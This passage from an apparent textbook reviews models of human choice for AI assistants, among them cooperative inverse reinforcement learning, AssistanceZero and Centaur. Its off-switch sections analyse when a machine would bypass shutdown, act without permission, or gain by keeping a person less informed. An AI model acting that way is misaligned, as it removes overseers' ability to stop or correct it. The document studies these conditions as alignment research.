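The machine's goal is to maximise the person's reward, so it doesn't adopt her desires as its own. A robot that learns from her morning routine that she wants coffee should fetch her some, not want coffee itself. Sharing a reward gives the machine a reason to learn what she wants and gives her a reason to teach it, so the designer doesn't have to add learning or teaching as separate goals.

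Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to planning by a single agent who can't see part of the state. In some best pair, both players' choices depend only on the current state and the machine's belief about the person's aims, so neither player needs to remember everything that has happened. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later gave a method that needs exponentially less computation and doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational.

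The best pair of strategies is a standard of comparison more than a plan for a product. It shows what the person and the machine could achieve if they agreed on their strategies before the person learned her aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow her half of the agreement.

### Why a watched person teaches

Standard methods of preference inference treat the person as if she were acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that using such a method is the machine's best response if she does act that way, but that she can sometimes do better by acting differently when the machine uses it.

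In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, as she would if she were alone, the machine concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each.

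| Her items | Their value | The machine's items | Their value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the machine's. By the same arithmetic, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The machine's replies are still its best responses when she does this, so the two strategies are an equilibrium. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because few values are that close to the middle.

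Teaching also depends on how much noise the machine expects in the person's choices. In simulations where a person steers a robot around a grid to show it which places are valuable, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that teaching worked best when the robot expected moderately noisy choices. The robot learns nothing from her path if it expects her to act at random. If it expects perfect behaviour, it predicts the same path for many different aims, so she has no way to show it which aims are hers.

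Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfect person in the assistance game with a softmax one. They build on a model of teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, in which a teacher picks examples by considering what the learner will conclude from them. In the assistance game the person isn't trying to teach for its own sake. She wants the task to go well, and she teaches to the extent that a better-informed machine is more useful to her. Leaving out the state and the machine's current action, the model is

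P(*h* | θ) ∝ exp(α × Q(*h*, *b′*; θ))

*b′*(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) × P(*h* | θ),

where *b′* is the machine's belief after it sees her action *h*, and Q is the payoff the pair can expect from then on. The value of her action depends on what the machine will conclude from it, and what the machine should conclude depends on how likely she is to take that action under each aim. The solution is therefore a fixed point. The model assumes that she can work out the machine's current belief and can see what it is starting to do before she acts.

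In one example, a person wants to make soup but her kitchen robot thinks she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn she waits. A robot that treats her as acting alone doesn't work out the recipe from this. A second robot, which expects her to teach it, concludes that she wants soup, because somebody who wanted salad and knew the robot was unsure would have added the spinach. Her actions are the same in both cases, but only the second robot ends up helping her make the soup.

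Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the person and the robot would cook the right one of four dishes if the robot began with no idea which dish the person wanted.

| Person's α | She ignores what the robot will infer | She takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect choice | 71% | 100% |

The cook in both columns is simulated, and the robot's assumption about her is correct. The figures therefore show how much teaching could help people who behave as the model assumes, but not whether real cooks behave that way. The experiment with coloured tiles described earlier is better evidence that people change their behaviour for an observer.

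There can also be more than one fixed point. For example, a person might request a red or blue object by pressing a red or blue button. Pressing the blue button for the blue object works, but so does pressing it for the red object, provided the robot expects that. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, which their equations don't explain.

### The off switch

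A person may also want to stop the machine, and whether the machine lets her depends on its model of her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that can take an action at once, shut itself down, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the machine off. Acting at once includes bypassing the off switch in any way. If the action happens, the payoff is its value to the person, which she knows and the machine doesn't. If it doesn't happen, the payoff is 0.

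Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person judges correctly with probability *q*.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good | If it is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a flawless person | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask a person who is right with probability *q* | 10*q* | −10(1 − *q*) | 10*q* − 4 |

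Asking beats acting when 10*q* − 4 is more than 2, so the machine defers only if *q* is above 0.6. This threshold equals the machine's confidence that the action is good. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, a machine that is more than 50% confident should ask the person only if her probability of being right is higher than its confidence. If it were 95% sure, she would have to be right more than 95% of the time. If it were certain, it would do at least as well by ignoring anyone who ever made a mistake.

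To express the threshold as a value of α, let the person make a softmax choice between allowing the action, worth ±10, and stopping it, worth 0. Then

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10α)).

Setting *q* to 0.6 gives α = ln(1.5)/10, or about 0.041. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β = 1/α, so in their notation the machine asks when β is below about 25. At α = 0.02 she is right 55% of the time, and the machine should act without asking. At α = 0.1 she is right 73% of the time, and asking is worth 3.3.

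The threshold for α depends on the stakes. If the action were worth only ±1, the person with α at 0.1 would be right 52% of the time, so the machine would no longer ask her. The softmax assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones fails for one of the researchers' own examples, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the stakes are high but the toddler can't judge whether the car should stop. In cases like this, a designer should estimate *q* directly rather than derive it from α, because an error in *q* can reverse the machine's choice.

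Asking helps the machine only because the person's answer depends on whether the action is good. If she approved a fixed share of proposals at random, the machine's expected payoff from asking would be that share multiplied by 2, so it would never gain by asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to lightning that might switch the machine off, which the machine has no reason to treat as advice.

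A designer might try to keep the machine deferential by making it less confident than the evidence justifies, but this can make it less useful. Suppose the action is good 95% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and the designer sets the machine's confidence that the action is good at 60%. The machine then asks her and gets 7.5 on average, whereas acting without asking would have given 9. In the researchers' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

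The machine may also have sources of information other than the person. If it could run a test that was right 90% of the time, following the test would give it 5 on average, while asking a person who was right 80% of the time would give it 4. It would have no reason to consult her even after seeing the test result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, in which the person is the only source of information.

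Asking also carries no penalty in their game. If each question carried a penalty of 1, the threshold for *q* would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, analyse such penalties with several models of a person with limited rationality, and confirm that a machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives the machine's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. The choice depends on five statistics, so a designer doesn't have to assume softmax errors, which are typically unrealistic according to the paper. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to a series of decisions.

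### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information and shows that the machine may then do best by sometimes acting without permission, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

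In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

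If the machine always asks, she can't tell which code it has. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The machine does best by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern. If the machine could tell her which code it had, it could always ask, and they would get (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

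Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the machine has observed, there is a best strategy in which it always asks. If the machine knows everything she has observed, there is one in which it never asks. It would be natural to expect the machine to ask more as she learns more, but this can fail. In a variant of the game, there are three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two new types of code:

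| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the machine to ask every time. She agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the machine to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which she refuses on version 1.0. This raises the average payoff to 4/3. Her better information makes the second plan possible, and in this case that plan involves fewer questions. Giving the machine less information, or a limited way to send messages, can also make it ask less.

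These strategies require the person to understand what it means when the machine asks. Garber and colleagues also consider someone who draws no conclusion from being asked, whom they compare to a level-1 player. In the first file game she makes the same choices as before, so the machine still runs legacy code without permission. In some other games, giving her more information lowers the payoff she shares with the machine. A machine that maximised this payoff would have a reason to keep her less informed, even though it was trying to help her.

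Garber and colleagues prove that such games exist but leave open how often they arise in practice. They also point out that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. If the person in the first file game values having the final say, the payoff of 1.75 overstates how good the machine's strategy is for her.

### A best response in a large game

The games so far are small enough to solve on paper. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, using ten block types, including empty space. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores 1, and each incorrect one scores −1. The game has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, while earlier studies of assistance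 games used fewer than 20.

To find a human model, the researchers first recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a skilled human assistant, and compared eight models. Two learned to build as well as possible by trial and error, one of them by a method that approximates softmax choice. Three imitated the recordings. The other three combined imitation with planning, using piKL, a method that looks ahead for actions that earn reward but favours those a person would probably take. piKL is roughly the softmax chooser with its uniform draw replaced by a draw from learned habits.

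The next table compares the most accurate imitation and combined models with the two reward-based ones. The error score measures how badly a model predicted the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Error in predicting actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate softmax | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning for reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
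| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-based models predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. Their predictions may have been poor partly because blocks can be laid in many equally good orders, and a planner that has settled on one gives the others very little probability. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitation with planning, which was nearly as accurate and built at about a human pace. Assistants trained with this kind of model also worked best when paired with the other simulated people.

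With the human model fixed, the assistant had to find a best response to it. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because placing blocks without knowing the plan mostly loses points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these estimates to simulate the results of each possible action. In 1,000 games with the modelled person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the blocks she had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the skilled human helper built only 3%.

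Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They weren't told which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When somebody broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

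This is direct evidence that a best response to a modelled person can help real people, including people whose behaviour was not used to build the model. But the sample was small, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested only one of their assistance-game assistants with people. The evidence that the choice of human model mattered comes from games between programs. The chosen model also does not explicitly represent what the assistant believes, so it describes a person who reacts to the blocks in front of her rather than one who deliberately teaches the assistant.

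### Instructions as well as actions

The Minecraft players couldn't speak to their assistant, but people usually tell a helper at least part of what they want. An instruction can enter the human model as another action, whose probability depends on the person's aims. If words and actions are independent once the goal is known, the machine multiplies their likelihoods:

P(goal | actions, instruction) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(instruction | goal).

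Suppose the travel assistant thinks the train and the car are equally likely before the traveller writes "book me a space". She would write this with probability 0.3 if she meant to drive and 0.1 if she meant to take the train and wanted a place for her bicycle. If the message were the only evidence, the probability of the train would be 0.25 and the assistant should reserve parking. But she has also just looked up the train times, which she would do with probability 0.6 before a train journey and 0.1 before driving. The combined odds are 0.1 × 0.6 to 0.3 × 0.1, or two to one in favour of the train, so the assistant should buy a ticket and reserve a place for the bicycle.

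The difficult part is finding the probability of a sentence, since nobody can list everything a person might say. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, use the language model GPT-3 for this. In outline, their program is:

```
infer_goal(actions, instruction):
    goal = draw(possible_goals)
    plan = make_plan(goal)
    factor(log_probability(actions, plan))
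    factor(language_model_log_probability(instruction, plan))
    return goal
```

The planner supplies the probability of the actions, and the language model supplies the probability that someone with this plan would give this instruction. The rest of the program infers aims from behaviour in the usual way.

Ying and colleagues tested the program on scenes in a grid world, where one character could give instructions to another about their shared plan and an observer had to work out the team's goal. The program's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the judgements of human observers, though, as with the lunch walks, this measures only agreement with onlookers. The program also identified the goal sooner and with less uncertainty when it had instructions as well as actions.

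*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) introduces CLIPS, a later system that also acts. It infers a person's goal from their instructions and actions together, then helps to achieve it. In a grid of doors and keys and in a simulated household, it was much better at identifying goals and helped more efficiently than GPT-4V, than a language model following instructions literally, and than a planner that saw only actions. Its advantage came from using the person's actions to interpret ambiguous or incomplete requests. The comparison with the planner is more informative than the one with GPT-4V, which is long out of date. It shows how much the instructions added to the same kind of inference.

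## Tests against the choices people make

The Minecraft assistant's human model was chosen partly by comparing how well eight candidates predicted recorded actions. Analysts of other games have to make similar comparisons, and which model performs best can depend on how they score the predictions.

### Keeping score

An analyst should score a model on held-out data, meaning choices not used to fit it, because a flexible model can memorise its training data. What the test shows depends on what the analyst holds out. If the held-out people faced the same questions as everyone else, a table of past frequencies will predict their choices fairly well. Holding out whole questions tests the model on new payoffs, and holding out whole experiments tests it on a new kind of problem.

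A common score is the negative log-likelihood, or log loss. Suppose a model gives a traveller an 80% chance of taking the train. Its log loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if she takes the train and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if she drives. The analyst averages the loss over many choices, and lower is better. A model that gives each of two options a 50% chance always scores 0.69, so a useful model has to score lower than that.

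The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach, and it depends on how consistent people are. When the train is worth 2 and the car 1, a softmax traveller with α at 1 takes the train 73% of the time. Someone who knew her program exactly would still predict only 73% of her journeys correctly, with a log loss of 0.58. Guessing, which is the floor, gives a log loss of 0.69, so a model that scores 0.60 has covered more than four fifths of the distance from the floor to the ceiling.

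Researchers can't read a real person's program, but they can estimate the ceiling by asking her the same question twice. This traveller would repeat her answer 61% of the time. But if she remembered her first answer and stuck to it, she would look more predictable than she is. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in their two-player games by treating a neural network's score as 100%, although a better network might score higher.

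A model can also predict a group's average perfectly but its members' choices badly. Suppose half of all travellers always drive and the other half always take the train. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of taking the train predicts the average exactly, but its predictions for individual travellers are no better than chance. A model that uses one earlier journey by each traveller predicts every choice correctly. If every traveller tossed a coin instead, the average would be the same, and 50% would be the best prediction for each person. A sales agent that sets one price for thousands of customers needs only the average, but an assistant that books travel for one person needs to predict that person's choices.

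### Choices between gambles

Psychologists have long studied choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The choices13k data set, which Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected for work published in 2019 and 2021, contains 13,006 of these problems. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, report that at least 15 people answered each problem, five times each.

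Because the groups are small, even a perfect theory wouldn't match the observed shares exactly. Suppose people in general choose a gamble half the time. In a group of 15, the observed share will typically be off by 6 percentage points if all 75 answers are independent, and by 13 points if each person gives the same answer five times. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between predicted and observed shares. The lowest achievable value for such a problem is therefore between 0.003 and 0.017.

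In their 2021 analysis, Peterson and colleagues turned theories of choice into neural networks by fixing parts of the calculation in advance. Many classic theories give a gamble the value

V = Σ *w*(*p*) × *u*(*x*),

where *x* is a possible payoff, *p* is its probability, and the sum runs over all the payoffs. If *w*(*p*) = *p* and *u*(*x*) = *x*, this is the expected value, and the network has nothing to learn about either curve. For expected utility theory, the network learns *u*, the curve that turns money into utility. For prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, it also learns *w*, so people can give a 1% chance more weight than it deserves. Looser versions let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, or drop the formula altogether. The fall in error at each step shows how much the extra freedom is worth.

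In this work, an unconstrained network beat every existing theory, and a mixture of classic theories matched the network. The mixture contains more than one version of *u* and *w*, and a second network takes both gambles as input and determines how to combine them. The theory doesn't explain why the combination changes, so it doesn't explain why a person would treat probabilities differently from one problem to the next.

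A theory can also help a network that has little data. Bourgin and colleagues (2019) first trained a network on artificial choices from a cognitive model and then adjusted it using real ones. The network starts with the theory's predictions, so it needs real data only to correct the theory's mistakes. Plonsky and colleagues (2025) instead gave a learning algorithm the components of a behavioural theory as inputs. Both approaches should help most when data are scarce, as they are for a designer who has records of only a few dozen journeys by one traveller.

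### Asking a language model what people will do

Instead of using a theory, a designer could ask a language model, which is trained on a vast amount of text about people, to predict what they will choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues tried this on 9,831 of the choices13k problems. When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted far too often that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The correlation for the smallest model was 0.57, so the more capable model exaggerated people's use of the rule more.

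GPT-4-Turbo's predictions had the highest correlation with people's actual choices, 0.64, but their mean squared error was 0.16. The reported correlations and errors together imply that the share of people choosing a given gamble had a standard deviation of about 0.22 around an even split. Predicting 50% for every problem would therefore have given an error of about 0.05. GPT-4-Turbo did worse because, when it reasoned, it named one gamble or the other, which amounts to predicting that everybody will choose it. Converting each of these answers into a prediction that 64% of people would choose the named gamble would have reduced the error to about 0.03.

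The language models sometimes made a different mistake when they answered without reasoning. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's answers. The best fit suggested that GPT-4-Turbo often predicted that people would choose rationally but in other cases ignored the probabilities completely. A forecaster who ignores them would treat a 10% chance of $30 as an even chance of $30 or nothing, and so would rate it above $10 for certain, although its expected value is only $3. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, with reasoning, to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions matched people's actual choices more closely than its predictions for people did.

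The excess of rationality may arise because language models learn from books and articles whose editors have removed many of the mistakes. People may not notice it, in part because they interpret others' choices much as a rational model does. In an earlier experiment, participants saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. Participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a rational model and 0.97 with GPT-4o's.

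People therefore seem to interpret others' choices as more rational than their own choices are. This strengthens the earlier objection to testing a program only against the judgments of onlookers, who may share its mistakes. The study didn't ask people to predict choices in the gambling problems, so it can't show whether they would have predicted them better than the language models did.

These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models in groups cooperated more than people do and differed less from one another. An analyst who used such models as stand-ins for human players in a game could overestimate how much people would cooperate and underestimate how much they would vary.

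### Centaur

If a language model predicts people's choices poorly, researchers can train it on those choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain text, with every choice and its outcome in order. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants in tasks that include gambles, slot machines, memory tests and planning problems.

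They then created a model called Centaur by continuing the training of the language model Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts, a process called fine-tuning. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the total. The training rewarded the model only for predicting the participants' responses, so it did not teach the model to write instructions.

For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and used it to predict the choices of the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments outside the collection. The table gives the log loss in each case for Centaur, Llama without the extra training, and a conventional cognitive model of the task.

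| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

A log loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It beat them in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in how many responses they allow and how predictable people are.

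In the test with a new cover story, participants looked for treasure by magic carpet, while the transcripts in Psych-101 described the same task with spaceships. In the test with a new number of options, they chose among three options in a task that had offered two. Guessing among three scores 1.10, so the cognitive model, with settings fitted to the two-option task, did only slightly better than guessing. Analysts of matching pennies had the same difficulty when they carried a noise parameter from one game to another. Centaur avoided it here, though Psych-101 did include tasks with more than three options.

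Binz and colleagues also let Centaur make all the choices in a task, so the transcript contained its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. In a planning task, its simulated players varied in much the same way as real ones. Some repeated choices that had just been rewarded, some worked out where each choice would lead, and others mixed the two.

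Centaur has had less testing on strategic games. Psych-101 mainly covers learning and individual decisions, and Binz and colleagues list economic games among the subjects they still want to add. In one test, Centaur predicted players' moves in four economic games. It was right 64% of the time when the players were people and 35% of the time when they were artificial agents with matching statistics. The researchers treat the lower accuracy as a sign that Centaur resembles people, since human participants also struggled to predict the artificial agents.

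### Were the cognitive models at a disadvantage?

Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models depends partly on how the researchers fitted those models. In *Centaur*, the article's preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) report fitting one set of parameters to all the training participants and using it for every new person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts traditional models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately and test them on that participant's later choices.

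An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all travellers take the train 90% of the time and the other half take it 10% of the time. A model with one setting for everybody predicts a 50% chance that any traveller takes the train, and has a log loss of 0.69. Centaur uses each person's earlier choices to predict the next one, so after a few journeys it could identify the kind of traveller and approach a log loss of 0.33. A simple habit model fitted to each traveller could do the same. The gap of 0.36 is larger than Centaur's average lead of 0.12 to 0.13.

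Individual fitting might not remove Centaur's lead in the real experiments. Many of the cognitive models learn from a participant's earlier outcomes, so they adapt somewhat even with shared parameters. But an analyst who will see many choices by the same person should compare Centaur with models fitted to that person.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) provides more evidence that the history of choices matters. It describes an experiment on the four tasks in which Centaur had done best, with the input changed in three ways: removing the instructions, replacing them with an order always to answer "J", and removing everything except the participant's past choices. Without the instructions, or with the false ones, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the past choices, it beat them on two. All three changes made its predictions worse.

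According to the article, these results suggest that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and doesn't truly understand its instructions. The test with the false instruction is weak evidence for this, because the transcript showed that the participant wasn't answering "J" every time, so a good forecaster would also have ignored the instruction. The test with only past choices is more informative, because it gave Centaur no information about payoffs. On the two tasks where Centaur still beat the cognitive models, it must have used regularities in the sequence of people's answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

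Regularities in a person's past choices are useful for predicting their next choice while the situation stays the same. They are less useful when the situation changes. If a traveller's train fare doubles overnight, for example, her old habits don't show how she will respond. An analyst who wants to know what a model has learned about payoffs should therefore change the payoffs and compare the model's new predictions with people's new choices.

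### Predicting one choice and producing a hundred

Namazova and colleagues distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole series of choices. In their example, a player chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through the game the odds swap without warning. People usually notice after several rounds and change machines. A model that predicts "the same as last time" will be right in most rounds, because people mostly stay with the machine that is paying. But if the model generates its own series of choices, it will keep choosing the same machine after the odds have swapped.

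Centaur played this game 32 times, with its own choices in the transcript. It adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama model adapted better, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. The comparison data came from a simulated learner rather than people, but the failure to switch is clear enough without an exact human benchmark.

Namazova and colleagues found a similar problem with human data in another two-machine game, in which players have either one or six free choices. People with six choices explore more at first, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as the cognitive model did, but when it played alone it didn't reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved like people in the same task, but they compared total points and an estimate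 of how much players valued information, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often players chose the better machine in each round. Matching people's total score is the easier test, since very different ways of playing can earn the same number of points.

In a third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players have to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. This test was not in Centaur's training data. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and produced more realistic play. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

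How much this matters in a game depends on how far ahead the machine plans. An assistant that makes one booking and then sees what the traveller does needs to predict only her next choice. To choose a policy for the next month, it has to simulate thirty days of her choices, adding each simulated day to the history it uses to predict the next. If its model of her never switched, it would expect her to keep driving long after the train had improved.

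The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also found large differences between Centaur and people in short-term memory and reaction times. A news report in Science (2025) mentions that Centaur could recall more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. Binz and colleagues had instead estimated reaction times from Centaur's uncertainty, assuming that people take longer when a choice is harder to predict. This approach explained 58% of the variation in reaction times with Centaur and 38% with the cognitive models. Both figures include differences between individuals. A model's uncertainty can therefore help predict how long people take, even if the model gives absurd answers when asked for a time.

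Cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Gary Lupyan objected to the model's purpose, telling The New York Times (2025) that prediction is the wrong goal for a science that aims to understand the mind. Binz agreed that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box". This limitation is acceptable to an analyst who only wants to predict a player, but not to a designer who has to infer the player's aims, because Centaur gives a probability for each choice without separating what the person wants from what she believes or gets wrong.

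*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a more recent critique, argues that researchers who test a fine-tuned model need to examine its training data carefully. This matters most for the test on new participants, because Centaur's training data included the choices of thousands of other people in the same experiments.

### From predictions back to a readable program

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a model that people can read. In the experiment they chose, each participant picked one of two products after seeing which of four experts approved of each. The experts' reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices in words. It suggested that people take the product with more approvals and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

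The researchers wrote this rule as a program and compared it with three existing theories, fitting every program to each participant separately. They used the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises adjustable parameters and is better when it is lower. The new rule scored 181.7, which was better than the existing theories, but Centaur scored 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In these, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised program allows for this by blending the two considerations:

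```
score(product):
    count  = number of approvals
    ranked = 1, 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 for each approval,
             from the most reliable expert to the least
    return sigma * ranked + (1 - sigma) * count

choose(A, B):
    return softmax(beta, score(A), score(B))
```

Suppose the first and fourth experts approve of product A, and every expert except the first approves of product B. A has two approvals and B has three, so the original rule always picks B. In the revised program, A's `ranked` total is 1.125 and B's is 0.875. A participant whose `sigma` is above 0.8 will therefore usually pick A, while others will usually pick B.

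The revised program scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. At least in this task, a few lines of code with two adjustable numbers per person predicted choices about as well as a model with 70 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the researchers revised it after looking at choices made by the same participants they scored it on. A test on new participants would be fairer. The method is still promising for modelling people, because an analyst can use a large predictor to find where a small program goes wrong.

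### ROTE

In that study, the language model proposed an idea and the researchers turned it into code. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, have a language model write the code itself. Their system, ROTE, is based on the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a script. A driver who doesn't know where a pedestrian is going can still predict that she will probably wait for the light at a crossing and then walk.

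ROTE begins with a record of what a person has seen and done. It can ask the language model to describe the record in words, and then asks for many short Python programs that would produce the same behaviour. The prompt tells the model to assume that the person follows fixed rules and moves between a limited number of internal states, such as "looking for a block" and "carrying a block". This assumption is often false, so a separate noise term allows for departures from the script:

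```
predict(history, now):
    programs = language_model_writes(history)
    for each program:
        weight = prior(program)          # higher for shorter programs
        for each (seen, done) in history:
            if program(seen) == done: weight *= 1 - e
            else:                     weight *= e / (number of actions - 1)
    return weighted vote of the best programs on what happens now
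```

Suppose there are six possible actions and `e` is 0.1. Each correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If two programs start with equal weights, then after 20 actions a program with one mistake has 45² = 2,025 times the weight of a program with three. A few observations can therefore eliminate most of the candidates. ROTE can also replace unlikely programs with new ones as it goes, which helped in the experiments when it started with only a few candidates.

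This noise term makes all mistakes equally likely, whereas softmax noise makes worse mistakes less likely. ROTE's programs contain no utilities, so the modelled person is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a slightly longer path.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where a character moves around and carries coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the grid or collecting all the green blocks, and recorded characters following them. Then they asked ten people to act out the same tasks without seeing the code. To compare ROTE with human forecasters, they had another 25 people watch 20 steps of a person's play and predict the next five.

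ROTE predicted the actions of both the scripted characters and the people better than three other methods. The first was a network trained to imitate the recorded actions, the second asked a language model directly for the next action, and the third used a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then reasoned backwards from the actions. Across all their tests, Jha and colleagues report gains of up to 50% in accuracy. Their language models were small even for 2025, so a stronger model asked directly might close some of the gap, though it might also write better programs for ROTE.

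They also report that ROTE predicted people as accurately as human forecasters did. For the scripted characters, their evidence is that the difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few forecasters, that doesn't show the two were equally accurate. ROTE did better than the forecasters on repetitive patterns such as moving in an L-shape, but the forecasters were much better at predicting somebody who was patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Moving the blocks to a corner is a goal, and knowing a person's goal helps to predict what they will do when something is in the way.

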